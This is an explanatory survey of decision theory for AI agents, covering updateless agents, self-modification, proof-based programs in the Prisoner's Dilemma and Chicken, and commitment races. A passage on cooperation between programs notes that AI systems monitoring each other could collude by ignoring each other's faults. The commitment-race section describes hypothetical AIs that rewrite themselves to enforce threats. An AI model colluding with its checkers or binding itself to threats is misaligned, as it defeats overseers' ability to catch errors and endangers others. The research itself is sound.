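Demski replies that an agent need not trust its early beliefs so much. Suppose we are building a UDT agent and want to give it our own prior, but are unsure whether that prior is P₁ or P₂. We would want the agent to find out which one is ours and then use it, instead of permanently compromising between them. We are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse. An agent that regards its prior as provisional can approve of later revisions. This openness to revision is consistent with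 its original values only if those values include a wish to find a better prior, in addition to a utility function and a starting prior.

Macé and colleagues give three reasons why their open-minded agent might still want to commit to a fixed policy. A fixed policy might take less computation. The agent might expect further thought to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. Or others might treat it better if its policy were fixed, for example because they could predict it more easily. Macé and colleagues think the agent would commit only if at least one of these reasons applied.

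A little inconsistency may be tolerable. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2012) considers a decision-maker who nearly always updates in the standard way but occasionally abandons a failed model for a new one. He proves that if such changes are rare, anyone trying to exploit them with a series of bets can win only a small amount. His setting has no predictors, however, and against Omega a decision-maker can lose every later reward through a single change of prior.

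Soto is less optimistic than Demski about combining the benefits of learning and not learning. An agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of problem can update in some cases and not in others, but it has to choose each time. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto adds that updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments because they can get stuck with bad priors. He and Demski agree that the right compromise depends on the environment. Soto thinks researchers should therefore study particular priors and environments, while Demski still hopes for useful general theorems.

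Cole Wyeth (2025) goes further in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, and blames the demand for consistency itself. A prior that doesn't capture something about reality is just a mistaken belief, which ordinary agents can correct as evidence accumulates but a UDT agent cannot. If UDT is extended to mathematics, the agent may therefore follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. Wyeth also asks how far back the agent's imagined commitments should go. If they go back to before its creation, in case its builders reasoned about its code, they date from when it knew nothing about the world. If they start soon after its creation, the agent could simply make them then, except that it needs time to think of them.

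Wyeth's alternative is "Son of EDT", an EDT agent that chooses its own commitments using everything it knows at the time. It pays on future digits but not on ones it has already computed. Wyeth admits that such an agent could make the same mistakes as UDT if it started rewriting itself as soon as it was switched on. It might also go through a series of increasingly obscure rewrites, but each would at least use the mathematics it had learned so far.

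### When an agent approves its successor

When Demski defended open-minded UDT in 2024, he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would avoid rewriting itself. *Understanding Trust* (2025), which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, sketches several such theorems. In their model, some actions are self-modifications that fix how the agent responds to certain observations. Each self-modification has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits or only pretend to.

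The simplest theorem concerns UDT1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For any policy that includes self-modifications, some policy without them behaves identically and is therefore just as good. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses the whole policy, and no version of the agent has to trust another. They want results for agents that cannot foresee exactly what their successors will do.

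UDT1.0 is more suitable because it chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now. It would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then so is each of that policy's actions taken separately. The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from this assumption.

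The third theorem has the agent reason about its successor. It assumes that each self-modification fixes only one later response and cannot force further modifications. The argument compares modifying with the best action that leaves the agent's code alone:

1. By a fairness assumption, modifying is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify, if the later self were going to give that response anyway.
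2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later response.
3. The agent assumes that letting its later self find the best response is worth at least as much as naming that response now.
4. It also assumes that the response its later self finds best will fit the best present action.
5. The agent knows that its later self follows UDT1.0 and will look for the best response in any case. Modifying is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves its code alone.

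Step 3 is the most demanding. Demski and his co-authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also has to reason about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. A variant in the paper's appendix replaces steps 3 and 4 with similar assumptions.

Fairness is also a strong assumption. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that choosing an action and programming a successor to choose it may be evidence for different things. A person programming an AI thinks much like other people, but the superintelligence that the AI becomes a thousand years later may think more like other superintelligences. If others respond to these similarities, the person may not want to leave the choice to the AI. Demski accepts that a theorem would have to exclude this case, and considers that assumption natural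 for UDT.

All these theorems use the same prior to evaluate the present action and the later one, so they support a UDT agent that keeps its prior but don't cover one that revises it. They also don't show that the prior is good. A UDT agent that loses $100 a week on an even digit can satisfy every assumption and still see no reason to change.

Demski and his co-authors suggest that a better account of early beliefs might solve part of this problem. They describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses, then tosses the coin again, asking for $10 on heads and rewarding agents that pay with $100 on tails. Suppose 29 of 30 practice tosses land heads, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 30/32. If the reward depends on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, UDT1.1 refuses, because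 paying is worthwhile only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the reward depends on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, UDT1.1 pays. The agent acts on the evidence only in the first case, although its prior is the same in both.

They would like an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way, and ignore them only where someone's prediction gives it a reason to. But a policy must then specify an action for each set of beliefs the agent might come to hold. A logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can assign probabilities to its own future beliefs. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that, with further conditions,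 it could support a version of UDT1.0 that learns mathematics and still approves of its successors.

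## Programs that read each other's source code

To approve of a successor, an agent has to predict what a different program will do. Programs face the same task in a program game, where each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code as input and outputs the player's move.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

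| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between copies. Players who choose their moves directly both defect and get 1 each, but players who choose programs can do better, because a program's move can depend on the code it reads. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

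The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls this equilibrium brittle. Adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make both defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

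A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes. Levine (2026) describes a remedy in *Math for AI Safety*. Each program has a small chance of acting without running the other, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that search for proofs about each other. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

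It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that he has put a version of this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right at first. In fact both FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate":

1. Suppose PA proves φ. Then PA proves that each FairBot cooperates.
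2. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so φ is true.
3. PA can verify steps 1 and 2, so it proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

The two programs can be in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided those systems share enough of PA.

The same use of Löb's theorem made an agent take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem, but here a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. The theorem leads to whichever action the program takes when it finds a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default.

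FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate, so no program can get 3 against it. The most a program can get is 2, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also shows. A pair of programs that always defect is an equilibrium too, and reading code doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their moves at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so by CDT's reasoning each program would have done better to print "defect". He replies that this comparison assumes an impossible outcome, since a program that defected would have met a FairBot that defected too. This reply is compatible with CDT when the choice is which program to submit. The opponent will read the submission, so the choice has a causal effect, just as Monday's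 edit did in Newcomb's problem. Against FairBot, submitting another FairBot causes a payoff of 2, and submitting a defector causes a payoff of 1.

FairBot itself never compares cooperating with defecting, so it isn't a counterfactual decision procedure. Whoever submits it has to make that comparison.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They give the example of someone with a cold, who could stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated and made the person much sicker, but it didn't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperated, but nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

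PrudentBot corrects the flaw by cooperating only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

To recognise FairBot as a suitable partner, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore needs PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. After this check, Löb's theorem secures cooperation between PrudentBot and FairBot, as it does between two FairBots.

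| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

The second check is hard to avoid. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this type considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves that both opponents cooperate with the program, so the program cannot tell them apart.

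No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The mind police raise the same difficulty for decision theories. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal definition that would exclude them.

### Searches that have to stop

FairBot's search may go on forever, so no real computer could run it. Critch's version, FairBot_k, checks every proof shorter than k characters and defects if it finds no proof of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues call essentially the same program DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Two copies cooperate only if the proof of their cooperation is shorter than k characters, and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit the proof's length.

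Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose the proof system proves that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f grows fast enough.

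The proof fits within the program's search limit because one general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k lengthens the proof by roughly the number of digits in k, which grows with the logarithm of k. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, this is 333 binary digits, while the program can search proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

However, the argument also requires the system to verify its own proofs, and a proof that another proof exists may be much longer than the original. Critch writes E(n) for the length needed to verify a proof of length n. His theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. He doesn't assume a specific form for E, but thinks it reasonable to expect E(n) to grow in proportion to n in practical systems.

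Duclaux and colleagues replace this expectation with a proof, for one fully specified system, that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is far weaker than the linear bound that later work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell assumed, but it is enough for cooperation, because k eventually outgrows any fixed power of log k. Even if every constant were 1, though, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would exceed k until k reached about 3 × 10³². The degree is only an upper bound, so cooperation may begin at a much smaller k. Duclaux and colleagues don't calculate the threshold, and Levine lists finding an explicit one as an open problem.

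Limiting proof length causes more trouble for PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited searches with suitable parameters. But PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails. With no limit, it can use PA+1 for this, but a limited program can only search longer proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search allows. Their example is a program that looks for a proof that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. This amounts to a chicken rule for one action. If the proof system is sound, the program finds no such proof and defects. The statement "This program defects" is therefore true, but any proof of it is longer than the program's search limit.

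As a result, they can't determine whether two PrudentBots that use the same limit for every search cooperate or defect. If the necessary proof fits within that limit, both bots cooperate. Showing that it fits would also settle an open problem in logic: whether a system can prove in about n characters that it has no contradiction of length n or less.

### Why a chicken-rule agent fails with FairBot

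FairBot doesn't evaluate the consequences of its own move, so spurious conclusions about them can't mislead it. Programs that do evaluate them need some protection. Duclaux and colleagues analyse DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. If it is provable that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is provable too, because its antecedent is provably false, so DIMCID finds a proof and defects. By Löb's theorem, once its search limit is high enough, DIMCID defects against any given opponent. This overturns an earlier claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. The mistake is harmless against CooperateBot, where DIMCID gets 3, but against FairBot it gets 1, where a provable cooperator would get 2.

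The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs like this by making the agent take any action that PA proves it won't take. But it also conflicts with FairBot's way of deciding whom to trust. The rest of this subsection is a derivation from the definitions of the two programs, not a theorem from these papers. Suppose an agent with the chicken rule plays against FairBot:

1. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, PA would also prove that it doesn't defect.
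2. The chicken rule would then make the agent defect, so PA would have proved something false.
3. If PA is sound, it therefore doesn't prove that the agent cooperates.
4. FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects.

The agent gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. How it would otherwise have chosen doesn't matter, because the argument uses only the rule.

A FairBot that uses a stronger theory can get around this. Take an agent that defects if PA proves that it cooperates, cooperates if PA proves that it defects, and otherwise behaves like FairBot. Its opponent is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1:

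1. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, PA could also prove that this proof exists and therefore that the agent defects. PA would then be inconsistent. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it proves that the agent never defects because of the rule.
2. Suppose PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+1 can verify that this proof exists and conclude that the agent will find it and cooperate. The opponent finds this conclusion and cooperates.
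3. PA can check step 2, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Both programs cooperate and get 2.

If the agent checks whether PA proves that it defects before checking whether PA proves that it cooperates, the opponent needs PA+2 instead of PA+1. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. In either case, the rule keeps a theory from proving the agent's move only if the theory is too weak to prove that the rule is never triggered. If the agent extended the rule to proofs in the opponent's theory, FairBot would defect again.

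The Alignment Forum post *yet more modal combat* proposes a program with a similar structure. It defects if a weak proof system proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only a stronger system proves this, and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, its first clause works like half of the chicken rule, because a proof that the copy cooperates is also a proof that the program itself does. With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, two copies cooperate by Löb's theorem for PA+1. The program also gets 3 against CooperateBot, without PrudentBot's check on third parties. But it and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other.

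An agent with the chicken rule can still cooperate with an exact copy of itself by proving what each move would yield, as in the earlier game between copies. This works because the agent never has to prove which move it will make.

Suppose an agent knows that it will face an ordinary FairBot and can submit either a program with the chicken rule or another FairBot. PA proves that submitting FairBot yields 2, but it can't prove that the chicken-rule program yields less, since that would require proving that the opposing FairBot defects, and hence that PA is consistent. An agent that looks for proofs of the best payoffs first, as modal UDT does, would submit FairBot, but one that changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement would keep the chicken rule and get at most 1.

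### How much programs need to know about each other

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to formalize games between programs with limited searches. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and AI systems wrote most of it. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proofs.

One of their theorems shows that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof in their proof system into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

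They also studied a set of eight programs, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. They found equilibria in which the players always cooperate, always defect, or both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations became fully cooperative. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot.

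In practice, programs may have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a probability distribution over the opponents it might be facing. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a threshold called its caution. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

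| Caution α | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At each of these levels of caution, every simulated population became fully cooperative at or above the threshold, and none did below it. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 changed the outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation.

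The sharp thresholds are less well supported than the theorems because they come from a small, hand-picked set of programs and assume that programs can't prove within their limits that certain searches fail. If programs can prove this, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but also in some separate ranges of low transparency. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout.

More cooperation isn't always desirable. Some safety methods have AI systems check each other's work, and systems that cooperate by ignoring each other's faults are colluding. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about one another. They also prove that reading the opponent's code becomes useless if each player can always find a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the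 original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

### Learning to predict oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can cooperate without seeing any code. Each agent learns to predict its own actions and observations, so it can notice that another agent tends to act as it does, perhaps because both are copies of one model or because they found similar solutions to the same task. It then reasons as EDT does, treating its own choice as evidence about the other agent's.

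Suppose an agent thinks its opponent will make the same move as it does with probability m. With the payoffs used for FairBot, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better if m is above 3/4. Exact copies should therefore cooperate, and so should agents that are similar enough.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that under certain conditions such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The main condition is that each agent's prior gives some probability to the true world, which contains the agent itself and everyone trying to predict it. They use reflective oracles to satisfy this condition for idealized agents. These agents favour worlds with short descriptions, and a world full of similar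 agents has a shorter description than one full of unrelated agents, so they expect some similarity from the start.

Self-prediction is almost the opposite of the chicken rule, because the agent tries to forecast its own choice. The agent can then face EDT's old problem of evaluating an action it is certain it won't take.

Self-predicting agents also lack FairBot's protection against exploitation. An agent that wrongly believes its opponent will match its move with probability 0.9 expects a payoff of 1.8 from cooperating, but gets 0 if the opponent defects. Unlike FairBot, however, self-predicting agents can cooperate with agents whose code they can't read or whose behaviour they can't prove anything about.

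### When the players should act differently

In the game of Chicken, each driver can swerve or go straight. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple version:

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Go straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. *Modal Chicken*, an informal forum post, looks for proof-based programs that play it well. NerveBot always goes straight and SwerveBot always swerves. CarefulBot is meant to swerve if and only if its opponent doesn't.

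One version of CarefulBot goes straight if PA proves that its opponent swerves, and otherwise swerves. It goes straight against SwerveBot and swerves against NerveBot. Two CarefulBots both swerve when they play each other. If PA proved that one of them swerves, the same proof would apply to the other, both would go straight, and PA would have proved something false. There is no Löbian loop here, because a proof that the program swerves would make it go straight.

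CarefulBot avoids crashes, but it is easy to exploit. A player who expects to face it can submit NerveBot and get 3, leaving CarefulBot's owner with 1. CarefulBot's owner can't do better by submitting another program, because going straight against NerveBot would yield 0. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, but so is the pair with the roles reversed, and each player prefers to be the one with NerveBot.

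A direct adaptation of FairBot to Chicken swerves only if PA proves that the opponent swerves. By Löb's theorem, two copies both swerve and get 2, and no opponent can get more than 2 against this program. But when it meets NerveBot, it goes straight and gets 0, although swerving would have yielded 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot loses nothing by punishing a defector, because defecting is also its best reply. In Chicken, punishing the opponent hurts both players, so a program's author has to weigh the deterrent against the risk of a crash.

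The post also proposes AstuteBot, which is designed to exploit more cautious programs. It goes straight if it can prove that its opponent would be able to prove that AstuteBot goes straight, and would swerve in response. AstuteBot uses a stronger theory than its opponent to prove this. According to the post, AstuteBot goes straight against CarefulBot, which swerves, and two AstuteBots both swerve. The author warns that these results may be nonsense, so they are better treated as conjectures.

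Barasz and colleagues observe that natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining, but do not show how to solve them. Two programs may each accept several agreements and still have no way to settle on the same one. The problem is probably harder with more players. Barasz and colleagues give the example of three programs that must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. Any two could form that majority, and reading each other's code doesn't determine which two should.

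## Committing early or thinking first in a conflict

In the game of Chicken, each player would like to be the one with NerveBot, but if both submit it, they crash. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Some of them commit to going straight without looking at their opponents. The rest, the responders, look first and swerve if the opponent has committed. When two responders meet, both swerve. If a share p of the population has committed, the average payoffs are:

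- for committing, 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p
- for responding, 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

Committing yields more than thinking first while p, the share of agents that commit, is below 1/2. If agents keep switching to whichever does better, the population settles at p = 1/2. Both choices then yield 2 on average, and a quarter of all meetings end in a crash. If nobody could commit, everyone would get 3.

This assumes that responders can recognise a commitment and always yield to it. It also assumes that two responders both swerve, although each could get 4 by going straight while the other swerves. They need some way to make sure neither does this, such as the Löbian cooperation between two FairBots. If they instead toss a coin to decide which of them goes straight, they average 2.5 each, and committing gives the higher payoff until p reaches 0.6. At that point, both choices yield 1.6 and 36% of meetings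 end in a crash.

Crashes become rarer when their consequences are worse. If the payoff from a crash is −98 instead of 0, an agent gains by committing only while fewer than 1% of opponents have committed. At 1%, one meeting in 10,000 ends in a crash. But this works only if agents know how many others have committed, and an agent that commits early may know little about that.

### Commitment races

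Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past bad behaviour created their present options. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

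An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning of the others' commitments, whatever the clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore lose the chance to commit first just by working out what a rival would do. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to become updateless before they have thought very much.

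In one of his examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Many years later, they meet and end up fighting an all-out war.

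These two standards can give similar splits. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize, where A's utility equals its share and B's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If A insists on the Nash split and B insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, they go to war over about 5% of the prize.

An obvious objection is that a clever AI would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo answers that agents do have a reason to think longer, but the advantage of moving first pushes them to commit sooner than is good for them as a group, and perhaps before they are wise. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

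Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI can do it by altering its code. Others may also find an AI's threats more credible, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

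### What it costs to respond

Soto argues that updateless agents don't avoid these problems, even though they never want to undo their earlier plans. If Alice will swerve when she learns that Bob has committed, Bob has a reason to commit. If she goes straight whatever she learns, he can't exploit her that way, but she will crash into him if he has committed too. As with the digits of π, she can't first examine the information and then decide whether to use it.

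Alice can become exploitable just by thinking about Bob's incentives, even if she never sees his move, because this amounts to a rough simulation of him. Soto imagines an agent that realises this partway through its reasoning. It commits to aggression at once, before it can discover anything that might make it back down, and if both players do this, they crash.

Soto describes early commitment as a risky bet on one's prior. In the Chicken game above, a committed driver gets 4 or 0, while a responder never gets less than 1. Responders might therefore survive longer, just as gamblers who stake only part of their wealth tend to outlast those who maximize their expected winnings. But Soto admits that responders might also lose most of their resources to exploitation.

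He doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Improving a Go program helps it beat humans, but not copies of itself. Similarly, smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences could easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

### How two consistent agents can crash

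Suppose Alice and Bob are both updateless, and each assigns prior probability q to the other having committed to going straight and 1 − q to the other responding. If q = 0.1, committing has an expected value of 3.6 and responding 2.8, so an agent commits. If q = 0.7, the values are 1.2 and 1.6, so it responds.

| Alice's q | Bob's q | What happens | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Both go straight | 0, 0 |
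| 0.1 | 0.7 | Alice goes straight, Bob swerves | 4, 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Both swerve | 3, 3 |

Suppose both agents have q = 0.1 and, just after Alice sees that Bob has committed, someone offers her a switch that would make her swerve. Swerving would now bring her 1 instead of 0. But accepting such offers amounts to a policy of responding, which has an expected value of only 2.8 under her prior, so she declines. Bob declines a similar offer for the same reason, and they crash even though both are reflectively consistent.

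The switch tests whether Alice's policy is best for her according to her own prior. It ignores Bob's prior, which also affects whether their policies are compatible. Accurate beliefs don't guarantee a good outcome either. In the population where half the drivers have committed, a quarter of the meetings end in a crash even if everyone knows that proportion. The two agents with q = 0.7 do best as a pair, although each is probably wrong about the other.

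### Learning without giving way

In a comment on Soto's argument, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. He takes learning to mean reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. Such an agent can find out everything about its opponent and still go straight, so it doesn't need to commit before learning about its opponent. Someone could punish the agent for having learned something, but they would be worse off for doing so.

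This is a good answer to the claim that agents must stay ignorant to protect themselves. Soto accepts it, but says that his argument never depended on ignorance. An updateless agent still has to use its prior to decide which facts its actions may depend on. When both agents have q = 0.1, Alice's policy is to go straight, however long she studies Bob. Yudkowsky's reply therefore prevents the crash only if the two agents' priors favour compatible policies.

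Another commenter suggests that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Thinking would then never put them at a disadvantage by their own standards, so they would have no reason to commit early. The commenter accepts that such an agent would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a mathematical fact. Soto answers that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they think. An agent that gives it up is safe only if most others do too.

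Another suggestion is for Alice to be unpredictable. Bob can exploit her responsiveness only if he can predict how she will respond, so she could make her choice depend on a quantum random number or on obscure details of her memories. But unpredictability also makes it harder for her to deter him, because he has to know that she might go straight in order to be deterred.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally recommended against simulating the other side before making a commitment of one's own. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

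### Making threats unprofitable

Yudkowsky's other reply concerns the Ultimatum game, in which two players can split $10 but get nothing if they don't agree. He considers $5 each fair. If someone demanded $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then be worth slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the other player would do better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand earlier wouldn't help. He also wouldn't try to hurt the other player in return.

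The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose responders go straight against a committed driver with a probability slightly above 1/4. A committed driver then gets slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3 against a responder, while two responders still get 3 each. If a share p of the other drivers have committed, committing yields about 3 − 3p and responding about 3 − 2.25p, so committing is never the better choice.

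Small disagreements about fairness also rarely prevent a deal. If one player thinks her fair share is $5.50 and the other thinks it is $5, the second accepts her demand with probability just under 10/11, so they fail to agree about one time in eleven. That is much better than the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems.

All this assumes that the other player knows the policy before committing. DiGiovanni (2026) raises a problem with this assumption in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Bob would be irrational to threaten Alice if he knew that she would resist. But he may have committed to the threat before learning this, because his prior implied that she would give in, and he may refuse to revise this belief for fear of losing bargaining power.

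Alice then averages 0.75 against Bob, but she could have had 1 by swerving. Her firmness is worthwhile only if it deters enough other opponents. If all the rest are responders, it must deter more than one in nine of those who would otherwise have committed. That depends on how many of them can read her policy in time and whether they share her view that 3 each is fair.

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve. He says he was describing properties a solution should have, not deriving one from first principles. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, because realistic agents are likely to have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, and a bully has less to gain from bullying the more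 such agents it expects to meet.

### Joint policies with a penalised fallback

One of Soto's commenters describes a pair of programs that could avoid the race. Alice's program has three rules:

1. Look for a joint policy that is best for both players together. If Bob's program will do its part, do the same.
2. Otherwise, keep Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would have got under the policy that Alice considers fair.
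3. Within that limit, get as much as possible for Alice.

Bob's program follows the same rules using his own idea of fairness. In Chicken, the joint policy might be for both to swerve and get 3 each. Suppose the penalty in rule 2 is 0.2. If Bob always goes straight, Alice's program goes straight with probability 0.3, so Bob gets 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and Alice gets 0.7. Bob does better by submitting a program that accepts the joint policy. Because Alice's program rewards him for cooperating, he also gains by studying it and has no reason to commit beforehand.

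The design works less well if the players disagree about fairness. Suppose Bob thinks Alice should always swerve and he should go straight half the time, which would give him 3.5 and Alice 2. Neither program accepts the other's policy, so both fall back on rule 2. Alice's program limits Bob to 2.8, and Bob's limits Alice to 1.8. Both players would have done better under either player's policy.

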